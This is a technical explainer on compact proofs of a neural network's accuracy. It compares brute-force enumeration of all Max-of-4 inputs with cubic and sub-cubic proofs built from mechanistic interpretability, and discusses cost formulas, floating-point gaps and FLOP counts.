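# Measuring proof compactness against brute-force enumeration of network inputs

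## Proofs about a network's accuracy and the brute-force check

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. Developers usually measure its accuracy by running it on fresh inputs and counting the correct answers. A proof of accuracy gives a stronger guarantee, because it shows, in steps that a person or machine can check, that the network answers at least a stated share of all its possible inputs correctly.

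For a small enough network, anyone can produce such a proof by brute force, which means running the network on every possible input and writing down all the arithmetic. A compact proof takes fewer steps because it uses knowledge of how the network arrives at its answers. That knowledge comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network's computation from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned explanations of this kind into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (NeurIPS 2024), and used the length of each proof to measure how much the explanation compresses.

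Jason Gross told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and then became a way of grading explanations. Both aims require measuring how much work the shorter proof saves over brute force and how much of the network's true accuracy it still guarantees.

### The test case: the largest of four numbers

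Gross and colleagues worked with about the simplest transformer one can build (a transformer is the type of network behind current language models). A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Here the tokens are the whole numbers from 0 to 63, so the vocabulary size *v* is 64. Each input contains four tokens, so the context length *k* is 4. The network has to output the largest of the four numbers, a task called Max-of-4 (Max-of-K in general). There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

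The network begins with an embedding, a lookup table that replaces each token with a row of *d* = 32 numbers. It then adds another 32 numbers that depend on the token's position in the sequence. Attention is the next step and the only operation that moves information between positions. The network gives its answer at the last position, so only attention from that position matters. The attention head compares the last token with each of the four tokens, including itself, and computes a score for each. Softmax exponentiates the four scores and divides each by their total, which gives four positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average information from the four tokens, then adds the result to the numbers at the last position. Finally, the unembedding, another table, converts the resulting 32 numbers into 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, and the network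 chooses the answer with the highest score.

The network has only one layer, with one attention head, and has no MLPs, the blocks of neurons that ordinary transformers place between attention layers. Its tables contain 8,320 weights in total.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had shown that one can rewrite a network like this as a sum of separate paths from input to output. Leaving aside some small terms for position, the sum is

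output scores = *a*₁·copy(*t*₁) + *a*₂·copy(*t*₂) + *a*₃·copy(*t*₃) + *a*₄·copy(*t*₄) + direct(*t*₄)

where *t*₁ to *t*₄ are the tokens and *a*₁ to *a*₄ the attention weights. The function "copy" looks up what attending to a given token does to the 64 output scores, and "direct" is the contribution of the last token by the route that skips the attention head. A further 64-by-64 table holds the attention scores, one for each pairing of a last token with a token it might attend to. So the question of where the network attends separates cleanly from the question of what it does with what it finds there, and most of the shorter proofs exploit that separation.

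The trained networks solve the task by attending to the largest token and copying it. When a token's value goes up by 1, its attention score rises by 1.236 on average. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the larger of two neighbouring numbers gets about 3.4 times the weight of the smaller, and a number larger by 5 gets nearly 500 times the weight. The score hardly depends on which token comes last. The score table is therefore close to rank one, meaning that a single column multiplied by a single row nearly reproduces it; the main component is about 620 times the size of the next. Each token above roughly 7 raises its own output score more than any other token's. The networks do not copy smaller tokens reliably, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The remaining parts of the networks have little effect. When Gross and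 colleagues deleted the position-dependent part of the attention scores, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Mean accuracy over all possible inputs was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 across networks, so an average network gets about 13,000 sequences wrong. Accuracy can be measured exactly because Max-of-4 is small enough for brute force. Gross told Filan that a complete run takes a minute to a minute and a half. Four was the longest sequence length for which the team found the brute-force proof feasible to evaluate. The example is useful because one can compare every guarantee with the true accuracy.

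### The theorem and the two halves of its proof

All the theorems in the paper have one form:

E[ *f*(*l*, *M*(*t*)) ] ≥ *b*

*M* is the network, *t* is an input and *l* is the correct answer for it. The function *f* scores the network's output against the correct answer, and E is the average over some distribution of inputs. The formula means that the network's expected score is at least *b*, the bound. Gross and colleagues let *f* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and weight all inputs equally, so the left side is the fraction of the 16,777,216 sequences that the network gets right.

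The template also lets a prover weight the inputs differently, because the shorter proofs handle inputs in groups and combine the groups only at the end. A distribution far from the one in training may give a poor bound, however. With a little extra work, the score can be the log-loss, which also accounts for the network's confidence. The theorem covers every input at once, for one network with fixed weights. Most earlier formal work on neural networks instead concerns local robustness, the property that small changes to one given input leave the answer unchanged.

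Each proof has two parts. *C* is a computation that takes in a network's weights and returns a number. *Q* is a mathematical argument that this number is never too high, whatever the weights:

for every network *M′* of this design, *C*(*M′*) ≤ E[ *f*(*l*, *M′*(*t*)) ]

A proof about a particular network consists of *Q* and a trace, which is a record of running *C* on the network's weights. The bound *b* is the value *C* returns. Gross told Filan that the team wrote *C* as a function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and *Q* with pen and paper, though both could be written in a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical arguments line by line).

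The length of the proof is then the length of *Q* plus the length of the trace. Gross and colleagues leave *Q* out of the count, arguing that even the list of a network's weights is much longer than any reasonable *Q*. This is clearly true for a large language model but debatable for a toy model with 8,320 weights, since some of the arguments run to many pages and would be longer in full formal detail. Still, leaving *Q* out probably changes little, because the traces run to millions of arithmetic operations even for the proofs that need the least computation. A single *Q* also serves all 151 networks, and each new network needs only a new run of *C*. The paper prints the arguments but not the traces, so a "proof length" in this literature is an estimate for a proof that was never written out in full.

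*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement in slightly different terms. It calls the program a verifier. The verifier takes in the weights and an interpretation of the network, encoded as a string, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must hold even if the interpretation is wrong, a requirement the paper calls soundness. Without it, someone could write "accuracy 100%" in the string and the verifier could simply return that figure. With a sound verifier, a wrong interpretation leads to a worse bound but never a false one. Gross and colleagues build the interpretation into the design of *C* instead of supplying it separately, but their *Q* serves the same purpose as the soundness requirement.

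A verifier can skip work and stay sound by assuming the worst about whatever the interpretation doesn't explain. It uses the interpretation's simplified account where there is one, and everywhere else it substitutes the values that would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this substitution a pessimal ablation, by analogy with the common interpretability experiment in which researchers knock out a component by setting it to zero or to its average. If the network would still answer correctly under the worst substitution, it also answers correctly with its actual values, so one calculation settles a whole group of inputs. If it might fail, the verifier counts the whole group as wrong, even where the network gets every member right, and this accounts for all the accuracy that a compact proof loses.

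### Brute force, the trivial proof and the line between them

The brute-force verifier avoids this pessimism by running the network on every sequence, comparing each answer with the true maximum, and dividing the number of correct answers by *v*ᵏ, the number of sequences. Its *Q* takes one line, because the verifier's output is the accuracy by definition, so the bound is exact. Gross and colleagues use this proof as their baseline because it treats the network as a black box. Its drawback is the amount of computation, since each additional input token multiplies the number of sequences by *v*.

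The other extreme is a proof that uses no information about the network. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, so a verifier that returns 0 for all weights is sound, and its trace is essentially empty. Gross and colleagues call this a null proof, and Wu and colleagues call it a vacuous verifier.

A proof's length means nothing without its bound, since the trivial proof is as short as possible but worthless. Many proofs between the trivial one and brute force also take no insight to write. A prover can run the network on half of the inputs, count the right answers, and treat the other half as wrong. For a network that makes almost no mistakes, this guarantees close to 50% accuracy with half the computation. As Gross pointed out to Filan, the guarantee grows linearly with the number of inputs checked until it reaches the true accuracy, provided the prover picks inputs that the network gets right.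 On Max-of-4, a prover can therefore guarantee 70% accuracy with about 11.7 million runs and no understanding of the network. This partial check is the fair comparison for a compact proof with a 70% bound, and it is somewhat easier to beat on tightness but harder to beat on length than the full brute-force check of 16.8 million runs. The difference between the two run counts matters when a compact proof saves a factor of three, but hardly matters when it saves a factor of a million.

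A proof can use the right inputs picked in advance, even though finding them would require running the network, because a proof's length measures only the time needed to check it. Gross told Filan explicitly that the time spent finding a proof does not count, whether that means months of a researcher's attention or the training of an auxiliary network. Finding a compact proof may take far longer than checking it, whereas for brute force the two times are nearly the same. A short proof is therefore not necessarily a quick way to learn how accurate a network is, at least the first time.

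Checking every possible input by brute force also requires a finite list of inputs. Gross and colleagues remark that brute force can be extended to some infinite sets, given suitable mathematical conditions on the set and the distribution. For language models, it is more practical to change the claim being proved. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper that Gross co-wrote, defines the baseline as running the network on every item of a given dataset and recording the computation. The resulting proof concerns the network's loss on that dataset, and the computation brute force requires grows with the size of the dataset instead of exponentially with the length of the input. According to the paper, the main obstacle to scaling so far has been that someone must write the proof by hand for each model and task. The paper outlines a way to build proofs automatically from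 a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes the activity in many layers at once using a shared set of features. The errors in that construction are still too large for a useful bound on a full model, although the bounds within a single MLP layer are informative.

### Units of length

Two units measure the length of a trace. The concrete one is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. (FLOPS, operations per second, measures a machine's speed.) For example, multiplying a 64-by-32 table by a 32-by-64 table produces 4,096 entries, each taking 32 multiplications and 31 additions, for a total of 258,048 FLOPs.

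The other unit, big-O notation, describes how the count grows. A computation takes O(*v*²*d*) steps if, once the sizes are large enough, the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of *v*²*d*. The table multiplication above, for example, takes *v*²(2*d* − 1) operations, which is always less than 2*v*²*d*. Doubling the vocabulary quadruples *v*²*d*, and doubling the width doubles it. Big-O notation leaves out the fixed multiple, so two proofs can have the same bound even if one takes fifty times as many steps as the other. A FLOP count shows that difference, but only for the particular sizes at which it was made. Gross and colleagues report both for each of their proofs.

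### Which proof systems count

A proof's length also depends on its formal language. Gross and colleagues allow any proof system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length. ZF and ZFC, the standard axiom systems for mathematics, qualify, as does the logic behind the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Dependently typed systems, such as Martin-Löf type theory and the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), do not qualify.

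A checker for a dependently typed system can run programs while checking a proof. One can write, in effect, "the brute-force program returns 0.9992 on these weights, by computation", and the checker will accept the line after running the program itself. A few symbols would then stand in for 16.8 million runs of the network. Measured by length alone, the brute-force proof would be about as short as the trivial one, leaving nothing for an explanation to compress. Gross, who works on the development of Coq, told Filan that the remedy is to use a first-order system or to measure checking time instead of proof length. The paper applies this remedy by counting the checker's own trace. With either measure, people can use Lean or Rocq as long as the count includes the hidden computation.

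The choice among qualifying proof systems matters much less. Writing out one multiplication from the axioms of set theory takes many more lines than it does in a system with built-in arithmetic, but the extra lines appear in both the brute-force trace and the compact trace and mostly cancel in the ratio of the first to the second. For the same reason, counting program steps is a reasonable substitute for counting lines of proof. Wu and colleagues likewise take length to be proportional to the verifier's running time.

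### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Gross and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap in these proofs. The argument *Q* is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the trace comes from a computer that works in floating point, usually with 32 bits per number, and rounds after nearly every operation. Connecting the two requires showing that rounding changes the verifier's output by less than some small ε and the network's own accuracy by less than some small ε′. The guarantee for the network as it runs is then *b* − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can supply both numbers, and leave this to future work. Wu and colleagues also set rounding error aside.

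The gap affects compact proofs but not a brute-force run that uses the same arithmetic as the deployed network, because such a run counts the network's right answers with rounding included. A compact proof needs a correction because it replaces the network's computation with different arithmetic and relies on *Q* to connect the two. Strictly speaking, the published comparisons are therefore between a complete brute-force proof and compact proofs that lack this correction.

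*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested how much the same gap between real and floating-point arithmetic matters for local robustness, using a certifier whose correctness proof assumes real arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found no rounding failures at the standard perturbation size. Failures appeared only at perturbations of around a millionth and below, which are too small to be of practical interest. Murray then altered a digit-recognition network by adding one million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. The two changes nearly cancel in real arithmetic, but in floating point the rounding errors on the larger numbers remain after the subtraction. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images,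 but for 24 of those Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On a similarly altered network for colour photographs, Murray found such a nearby image for 370 of the approved images.

For the Max-of-4 networks, which come from ordinary training, this suggests that ε and ε′ are tiny. A rounding error can change the accuracy only on inputs where the top two output scores nearly tie. But the evidence that ε and ε′ are tiny is by analogy, and a proof is meant to avoid relying on such evidence.

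Tools for closing the gap have appeared since 2024. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean framework that can interpret a single definition of a network over exact real numbers or 32-bit floats, so that statements about the two versions at least concern the same object. Murray went further for one class of networks, building a certifier that accounts for rounding, with the underlying theory checked in Rocq. That theory requires each activation function to act on one number at a time and to introduce no rounding of its own. Softmax violates both requirements, so the method does not yet apply even to a one-layer transformer that picks the largest of four numbers.

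## How the cost grows with vocabulary size and context length

The first kind of evidence about proof length is a formula derived by hand. To derive it, one multiplies the number of passes through each loop in the verifier's program by the work in one pass, then keeps the terms that grow fastest. The result depends only on the vocabulary size *v*, the context length *k* and the width *d*, so it is the same for all 151 networks. Gross and colleagues assume that *v* is larger than both *k* and *d*.

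### Running the network on every input

Brute force has to run all *v*ᵏ sequences. Ignoring constant factors, one run takes

- *kvd* steps to embed the tokens, if the program finds each token's row by multiplying the whole table by a vector with a single 1 in it (a direct lookup costs almost nothing);
- *kd*² steps for each of the four *d*-by-*d* weight tables inside the attention head;
- *k*²*d* steps to compare the positions with one another;
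- *kvd* steps to compute output scores, because standard code does this at all *k* positions even though Max-of-K uses only the last.

Since *k* and *d* are both smaller than *v*, the terms *kd*² and *k*²*d* are smaller than *kvd*. One run therefore takes O(*kvd*) steps, and all the runs together take O(*v*ᵏ · *kvd*) = O(*v*ᵏ⁺¹*kd*), which is the formula in the paper. A more efficient program would look up the embeddings and compute output scores only at the last position, taking *vd* + *kd*² steps per run. At Max-of-4 sizes that is 6,144 steps instead of 8,192, which makes little difference. The number of sequences matters much more. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the total number of brute-force steps by 32, and adding a fifth token multiplies it by 80.

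A formula in *v* and *k* applies only to a finite vocabulary, but brute force can also work on some infinite sets of inputs. Martín Escardó's post *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), on the blog Mathematics and Computation, presents programs that check a property of every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and still finish. A program that always reaches an answer reads only finitely many digits before it stops. The set of infinite binary sequences is compact, a topological property which here guarantees that a single depth *n* is enough for every input, so checking the 2ⁿ possible openings checks all the sequences. The whole numbers are not compact, and a general method for checking a property of all of them would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Gross and colleagues rely on Escardó's result when they remark that, even with infinitely many inputs, the network's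 average score is computable if the set of inputs is compact and its probability density is computable.

A problem can be computable but still take too long to solve in practice. The simplest of Escardó's programs takes time exponential in *n*. Comparing two functions took 1.6 seconds when the deeper one read the digit at position 15, and 61 seconds when it read the digit at position 20. Faster versions construct only the digits that a function uses, but this probably wouldn't help much with a transformer, which uses every token it receives.

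### Storing the paths as tables

The cubic proof first splits the network into its attention-score, copying and direct paths. The verifier computes five tables once and stores them. Two hold attention scores and two hold what the head copies to the output, with one table in each pair for tokens and one for positions. The fifth holds the direct path. The largest tables have *v*² entries, each of which takes about *d* multiplications, so the whole step takes O(*v*²*d*) operations.

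These tables alone would speed up brute force. Each run would look up *k* attention scores, apply softmax, and take a weighted sum of *k* rows of *v* output scores. This takes *kv* steps instead of *kvd*, so running all the sequences takes O(*v*ᵏ⁺¹*k*) steps. In exact arithmetic, this reduces the work by a factor of *d* without changing the answers. The prover needs to know the network's architecture, but not how its trained weights find the largest number.

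### Why pure sequences are enough

The number of sequences is still *v*ᵏ. To reduce how many must be checked, Gross and colleagues define a pure sequence as one with at most three distinct tokens: the largest token, the last token, and optionally a third that is smaller than the largest. The sequence (12, 50, 30, 7), whose largest token is 50 and last token is 7, is not pure because it contains both 12 and 30. Replacing either of these with the other gives two adjacent pure sequences, (12, 50, 12, 7) and (30, 50, 30, 7). If the network is right on both, it must be right on the original.

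To see why, pick one wrong answer and ask how far its output score is ahead of the right answer's. Let *wᵢ* be the exponentiated attention score of the token at position *i*, and let *rᵢ* be the lead that the wrong answer would gain if the head attended only to that token. The value of *rᵢ* is negative for the largest token, since copying it favours the right answer. The head's total contribution to the wrong answer's lead is the weighted average

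(*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *wₖrₖ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₖ*)

and the network avoids this wrong answer as long as the lead, including the direct path's share, stays below zero.

To bound the weighted average, the argument has to use the fact that softmax fixes the weights once the tokens are known. The simplest bound, which puts all the weight on the largest member, gives a guarantee of 0% because it doesn't rule out a network that ignores the largest token, and such a network would give wrong answers.

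Suppose that *c* positions hold tokens other than the largest, leaving the last position aside. Let *A* be the sum of *wr* over the remaining positions and *B* the sum of *w* over them. The lead on the mixed sequence is then

(*A* + *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w_c r_c*) / (*B* + *w*₁ + … + *w_c*)

and the lead on the pure sequence with *c* copies of token *j* is

(*A* + *c wⱼrⱼ*) / (*B* + *c wⱼ*).

The mixed fraction's numerator is the average of the numerators of the *c* pure fractions, and its denominator is the average of their denominators. A fraction formed this way from fractions with positive denominators always lies between the smallest and the largest of them, so the mixed sequence cannot be worse than the worst of its adjacent pure sequences.

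For example, suppose the largest token has weight 1 and lead −7, the last token has negligible weight, and two smaller tokens have weights 0.3 and 0.1 and leads +10 and +20, respectively. Two copies of the first smaller token give (−7 + 6)/1.6 = −0.63. Two copies of the second give (−7 + 4)/1.2 = −2.5. One of each gives (−7 + 5)/1.4 = −1.43, which lies between the other two results.

If attention scores depend on position, the plain averages become weighted averages, but the conclusion still holds. The direct path depends only on the last token, so it adds the same amount to the mixed sequence and to the pure ones. Gross and colleagues give a longer proof, in which they repeatedly replace two unequal tokens with two copies of one or the other until no unequal pair remains.

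### From pure sequences to *v*³*k*²

If order is ignored, four numbers identify a pure sequence: the largest token, the last token, the third token and the number *c* of copies of the third. There are at most *v*³*k* combinations, or about a million for Max-of-4, but many are impossible because the last and third tokens cannot exceed the largest. Counting the passes through the published algorithm's loops gives 178,816 cases, compared with 16.8 million sequences.

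The same tokens can also appear in different orders. With the last token fixed, there are up to 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways to choose which positions hold the third token, which is 8 for Max-of-4 but 524,288 for Max-of-20. For each case, the verifier tests only two of these arrangements, with the copies of the third token in the positions that attract either the most attention or the least. One of the two must be the worst arrangement, because the wrong answer's lead either only rises or only falls as the copies move to positions that attract more attention. The head copies only a tiny amount from the positions themselves, and the verifier adds the worst value of this amount over all positions.

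The verifier saves computation in a third way by finding the strongest wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token that the head might copy, then storing the results in tables. Comparing the right answer with all *v* − 1 wrong ones in every case would make the computation scale as *v*⁴. The strongest wrong answer may be 12 on the direct path and 40 on the copying path. The verifier then tests the network against a combined wrong answer that does not exist, which is pessimistic but sound. Each of the *v*³*k* cases needs only a softmax over *k* scores and a sum of *k* terms, which takes O(*k*) steps, so the total is O(*v*³*k*²). Building the tables takes O(*v*²*d*) steps, which is less than *v*³ because *d* is less than *v*.

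Last, the verifier uses the results on pure sequences to count all the sequences they cover. Take the sequences whose largest token is 50 and whose last token is 7, with two other tokens below 50. There are 3 ways to place those two tokens and 50 choices for each, so the group has 3 × 50² = 7,500 members. If 45 of the 50 smaller tokens pass the test in pure form, the verifier adds 3 × 45² = 6,075 to its count and treats every sequence containing any of the other five as wrong. This multiplication removes *k* from the exponent, since the verifier never lists the members of a group. Adding a fifth token to the input multiplies the computation needed for the cubic proof by 25/16, compared with 80 for brute force.

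### Avoiding every loop over *v*³ cases

For a large vocabulary, *v*³ operations are still too many. A faster verifier cannot try every possible third token for each pair of largest and last tokens, or go through all the wrong answers for each of *v*² pairs. Gross and colleagues remove both kinds of loop by using what they know about the trained network.

They replace the loop over third tokens with a gap, a number *g* such that the network answers correctly whenever all the smaller tokens are at least *g* below the largest. For each gap, the verifier tests one imaginary worst case, which combines the greatest attention that any token in that range attracts with the greatest harm that copying any such token could do. This works because attention falls steeply as tokens get further below the largest. In the network that the paper examines most closely, attending fully to the largest token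 typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead, while attending fully to some other token can put a wrong answer about 43 points ahead. A token 1 below the largest gets roughly a third of the largest token's weight, so its harm can reach about 13 points and its identity matters a great deal. The harm is about 1.1 points at a distance of 3 and about 0.3 at 4, small enough that the verifier can ignore which token it is.

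The gaps in that network are usually between 1 and 5, and relying on them excludes about 6.9% of sequences, in which some token is too close to the largest. The verifier receives the gaps in a table with about *v*²*k* entries and only has to check them. The time spent finding the table doesn't count towards the proof's length, although Gross and colleagues note that the obvious way to find it takes longer than the brute-force proof.

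The verifier can eliminate the loops over wrong answers by taking worst cases in a different order. Adding the direct path for each last token to the copying path for each largest token, for every wrong answer, takes *v*³ additions. Instead, the verifier can first find the worst direct contribution to each answer over all last tokens, which takes *v*² steps and produces a row of *v* numbers. Adding this row to each row of the copying table takes another *v*² steps.

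Separating worst cases in this way can make the bound much looser. Suppose a verifier needs the minimum of *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where *f* is roughly some quantity *q*(*y*) between 0 and 10, and *g* is roughly −*q*(*y*). The true minimum is near 0. But if the verifier minimises *f* and *g* separately, it uses a different value of *y* for each and gets about −10. Gross and colleagues avoid this with what they call the mean+diff trick. The verifier averages *f* over *x*, adds this average to *g* before minimising, and then separately minimises the difference between *f* and its average. Since *f* hardly varies with *x*, this difference is small and the answer is again near 0. No step loops over all three variables, so the trick doesn't change the formula for the amount of computation, but it raises the average bound on Max-of-4 from 35% to 70%.

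With these changes the verifier has *v*²*k* cases, each with a softmax over *k* tokens, so checking them takes on the order of *v*²*k*² operations. Computing the tables for the three paths still takes on the order of *v*²*d* operations. The total is therefore sub-cubic, at O(*v*²*k*² + *v*²*d*).

### Approximating the tables

The *v*²*d* term comes from multiplying out matrices with *v*² entries. A verifier can avoid this if it can show that a matrix is close to a simpler one. The matrix of attention scores by token is nearly rank one, and the verifier can extract its main component from the smaller weight matrices in O(*vd*²) steps. It must then bound the remaining error, which is hard to do without multiplying everything out.

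One method, the max row-diff trick, applies when the error is a product *AB*, with *A* of size *v* by *d* and *B* of size *d* by *v*. The verifier computes the spread of each row of *B*, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. For each row of *A*, it multiplies the absolute values of the entries by the corresponding spreads and adds the results. The sum is an upper bound on the difference between any two entries in the same row of *AB*. The calculation takes about 2*vd* steps, whereas the full product takes *v*²*d*.

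Gross and colleagues tried several methods on the network they examined most closely. Raising a token's value by 1 raises its score by about 7 in this table's units, so dividing each ceiling on the error by 7 gives the largest difference in token value that the error might cancel.

| How the verifier limits the error in attention scores | Cost | Ceiling on the error | In steps of token value |
|---|---|---|---|
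| Multiply out the whole product | *v*²*d* | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick, after removing two main components from each factor | *vd*² | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | *vd*² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors, multiplied together | *vd*² | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick applied through all four factors in turn | *vd* | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors, multiplied together | *vd* | 2,732 | 390 |

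(The largest singular value of a table is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.)

The true error is the same in every row. The rows differ in how much the verifier can establish about it, which is little for the methods that need the least computation. If the error could be as large as 14 steps, the verifier can rely on the network's attention only when every smaller token is at least 14 below the largest. About 40% of four-token sequences meet that condition, and the proof that uses this method gives a correspondingly low average bound of 32%. If the error could be as large as 390 steps, no sequence of distinct tokens between 0 and 63 would qualify.

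The ceilings grow because the four factors look like random noise once their main components are removed. When Gross and colleagues replaced the factors' entries with random numbers of the same distribution, the error in the product averaged 1.31, not far from the true 1.85. The error stays small because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. A verifier that has not multiplied the factors cannot rule out that they line up in the worst possible way, so its ceiling must allow for that case.

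The direct path is easier because the verifier only has to show that the path's contribution is small and depends little on the last token. A loose upper bound is often enough for this, and the computation for this path also falls from *v*²*d* to *vd*.

No such attempt has worked for the copying path. Its table has to send each of the 64 tokens to its own answer, so the verifier must check that each token raises its own score more than it raises the other 63. No single component dominates this table, and dropping the smaller ones would blur the differences the verifier has to confirm. Gross and colleagues link the difficulty to not knowing how the head fits the copying of 64 tokens into 32 dimensions, although they know that it copies them. They expect a faster check to need a more elaborate algorithm for convex hulls (the convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains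 them).

As a result, *v*²*d* remains in the cost formula for all of the paper's sub-cubic proofs. Approximating the other two paths reduces part of the verifier's computation but not the term that dominates it at Max-of-4 sizes.

### The floor

The need to read the network's weights limits how short a proof with a useful bound can be. The verifier's output must be sound for every possible set of weights, so if it never reads some weight, its output must still be correct when that weight takes the most damaging value. For example, if the verifier doesn't read the unembedding weights that produce the score for answer 5, it has to allow for values so extreme that the network outputs 5 for nearly every input.

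Skipping other weights does less damage. Suppose the verifier skips the 32-number embedding row for token 17. It can then guarantee nothing about the 6.1% of sequences that contain 17, but its guarantee for the others still holds. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 6.1 percentage points and saves reading only 32 of the 8,320 weights. Skipping more than a few rows soon makes the bound useless.

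A verifier with a good bound must therefore read nearly all the weights, so the computation it needs is at least proportional to their number. There are 2*vd* + 4*d*² + *kd* weights, which is O(*vd*) when *v* is larger than *k* and *d*, so O(*vd*) is the natural target for each part of a proof. The methods in the last two rows of the table above meet this target for the attention scores, and the direct path can be checked in O(*vd*) with a usable bound. For a whole proof to meet it, someone would have to find a fast check for the copying path and remove the *v*²*k*² term, which comes from looping over pairs of largest and last tokens.

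The second task becomes more important than the first as sequences get longer. The terms *v*²*k*² and *v*²*d* are equal when *k*² = *d*, which for a width of 32 happens between five and six tokens. For Max-of-20, *k*² is 400, so the loop over pairs would dominate the formula even if checking the copying path took no computation.

### The predicted saving

Putting *v* = 64, *k* = 4 and *d* = 32 into the formulas gives the following values. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the values are not operation counts.

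| Proof | Formula | Value | Brute force divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | *v*ᵏ⁺¹*kd* | 2³⁷ (137 billion) | 1 |
| Brute force with stored tables | *v*ᵏ⁺¹*k* | 2³² (4.3 billion) | 32 |
| Cubic | *v*³*k*² | 2²² (4.2 million) | 32,768 |
| Sub-cubic | *v*²*k*² + *v*²*d* | 196,608 | about 700,000 |
| Reading each weight once | 2*vd* + 4*d*² + *kd* | 8,320 | about 16.5 million |

Brute force is predicted to take *v*ᵏ⁻²*d*/*k* times as much computation as the cubic proof, or 2¹⁵ times as much for Max-of-4, but the cubic proof's bound averages about 95%. Storing tables accounts for a factor of *d* = 32, and grouping the inputs accounts for the remaining *v*ᵏ⁻²/*k* = 1,024.

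The ratio depends heavily on input length. With two tokens it falls to 16, all from the stored tables, because every two-token sequence is already pure and grouping removes nothing. With five tokens the ratio is 1.7 million, and with twenty it is about 5 × 10³². A large ratio may therefore reflect a long input more than a deep explanation, because the argument about pure sequences is the same at every length, while brute force has to check 64 times as many sequences with each added token.

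Constant factors can change these ratios considerably. Gross and colleagues counted about 2⁴⁷ floating-point operations for brute force and about 2²⁵ for the cubic proof, a ratio 128 times the predicted one.

The cost formulas also don't predict the bound, which can change as the sizes grow. A token 3 below the largest gets about a fortieth of the largest token's weight. Two such tokens do little harm, but a sequence of twenty can contain eighteen of them besides the largest and the last. If attention fell off at the same rate, those eighteen would together get nearly half as much weight as the largest token. The cubic formula predicts only a 25-fold increase in cost from four tokens to twenty, but the average bound falls from 95% to 88% on networks trained for the longer task. The largest vocabulary in the study is 128. The formulas predict how the cost would grow for a vocabulary of 50,000,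 but nobody has measured what bound a proof would give at that size.

Depth does not appear in the formulas because every network in the study has one layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how error grows in deeper networks. If a verifier replaces the numbers inside a network with a simpler approximation, the error after each layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by that layer's Lipschitz constant, plus any new error the layer adds. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If each layer can double distances, an error in the first layer may be 1,024 times as large ten layers later. The compute needed for this calculation grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so a verifier could work through a deep network efficiently and still end with a vacuous bound.

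## Counting the verifier's floating-point operations

The complexity formulas leave out constant factors, so Gross and colleagues counted the floating-point operations that each verifier performs. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all 151 Max-of-4 networks. Two are brute force and the cubic proof. The other 100 are variants of the sub-cubic proof, one for each combination of three design choices with 10, 5 and 2 options. One of these choices is how to limit the error when the verifier approximates the attention scores.

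Each strategy has a FLOP count and gives a bound for each network. Gross and colleagues measure tightness by dividing the bound by the network's true accuracy. On Max-of-4, the division hardly changes the bound because the true accuracy averages 99.92%.

### Phantom tensors

Gross and colleagues counted operations without carrying them out by running their code on what they call phantom tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a phantom tensor has only the array's shape. When the program multiplies a phantom 64-by-32 tensor by a phantom 32-by-64 tensor, it produces a phantom 64-by-64 tensor and adds roughly 260,000 operations to a running total. Multiplying the count for a single run by the number of runs gives a total even for computations that no computer could finish.

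The counts are approximate, and the paper rounds them to the nearest power of 2. Two proofs listed at 2²¹ may therefore differ in length by nearly a factor of two, and the ratio of two listed counts may be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction.

For singular value decomposition (SVD), Gross and colleagues count only the operations needed to check the result. SVD is the standard method for splitting a table into components ranked by size, and a program finds those components by repeated approximation. The prover can write the finished decomposition into the proof, so the verifier doesn't have to find it. The verifier confirms that the components' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then multiplies the decomposition out to see whether it gives the original table. For the 64-by-32 embedding, this takes about 330,000 operations.

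### Results for four numbers

The latest version of the paper, from December 2024, gives these averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | FLOPs | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 70.2% |
| Fully quadratic | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 28.3% |

The compression ratio is the number of floating-point operations in the brute-force proof divided by the number in the shorter proof. On these figures, the cubic proof has a compression ratio of 2²², or about 4.2 million, and its bound is less than 5 points below the true accuracy. The sub-cubic proof needs a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but its bound is 25 points lower.

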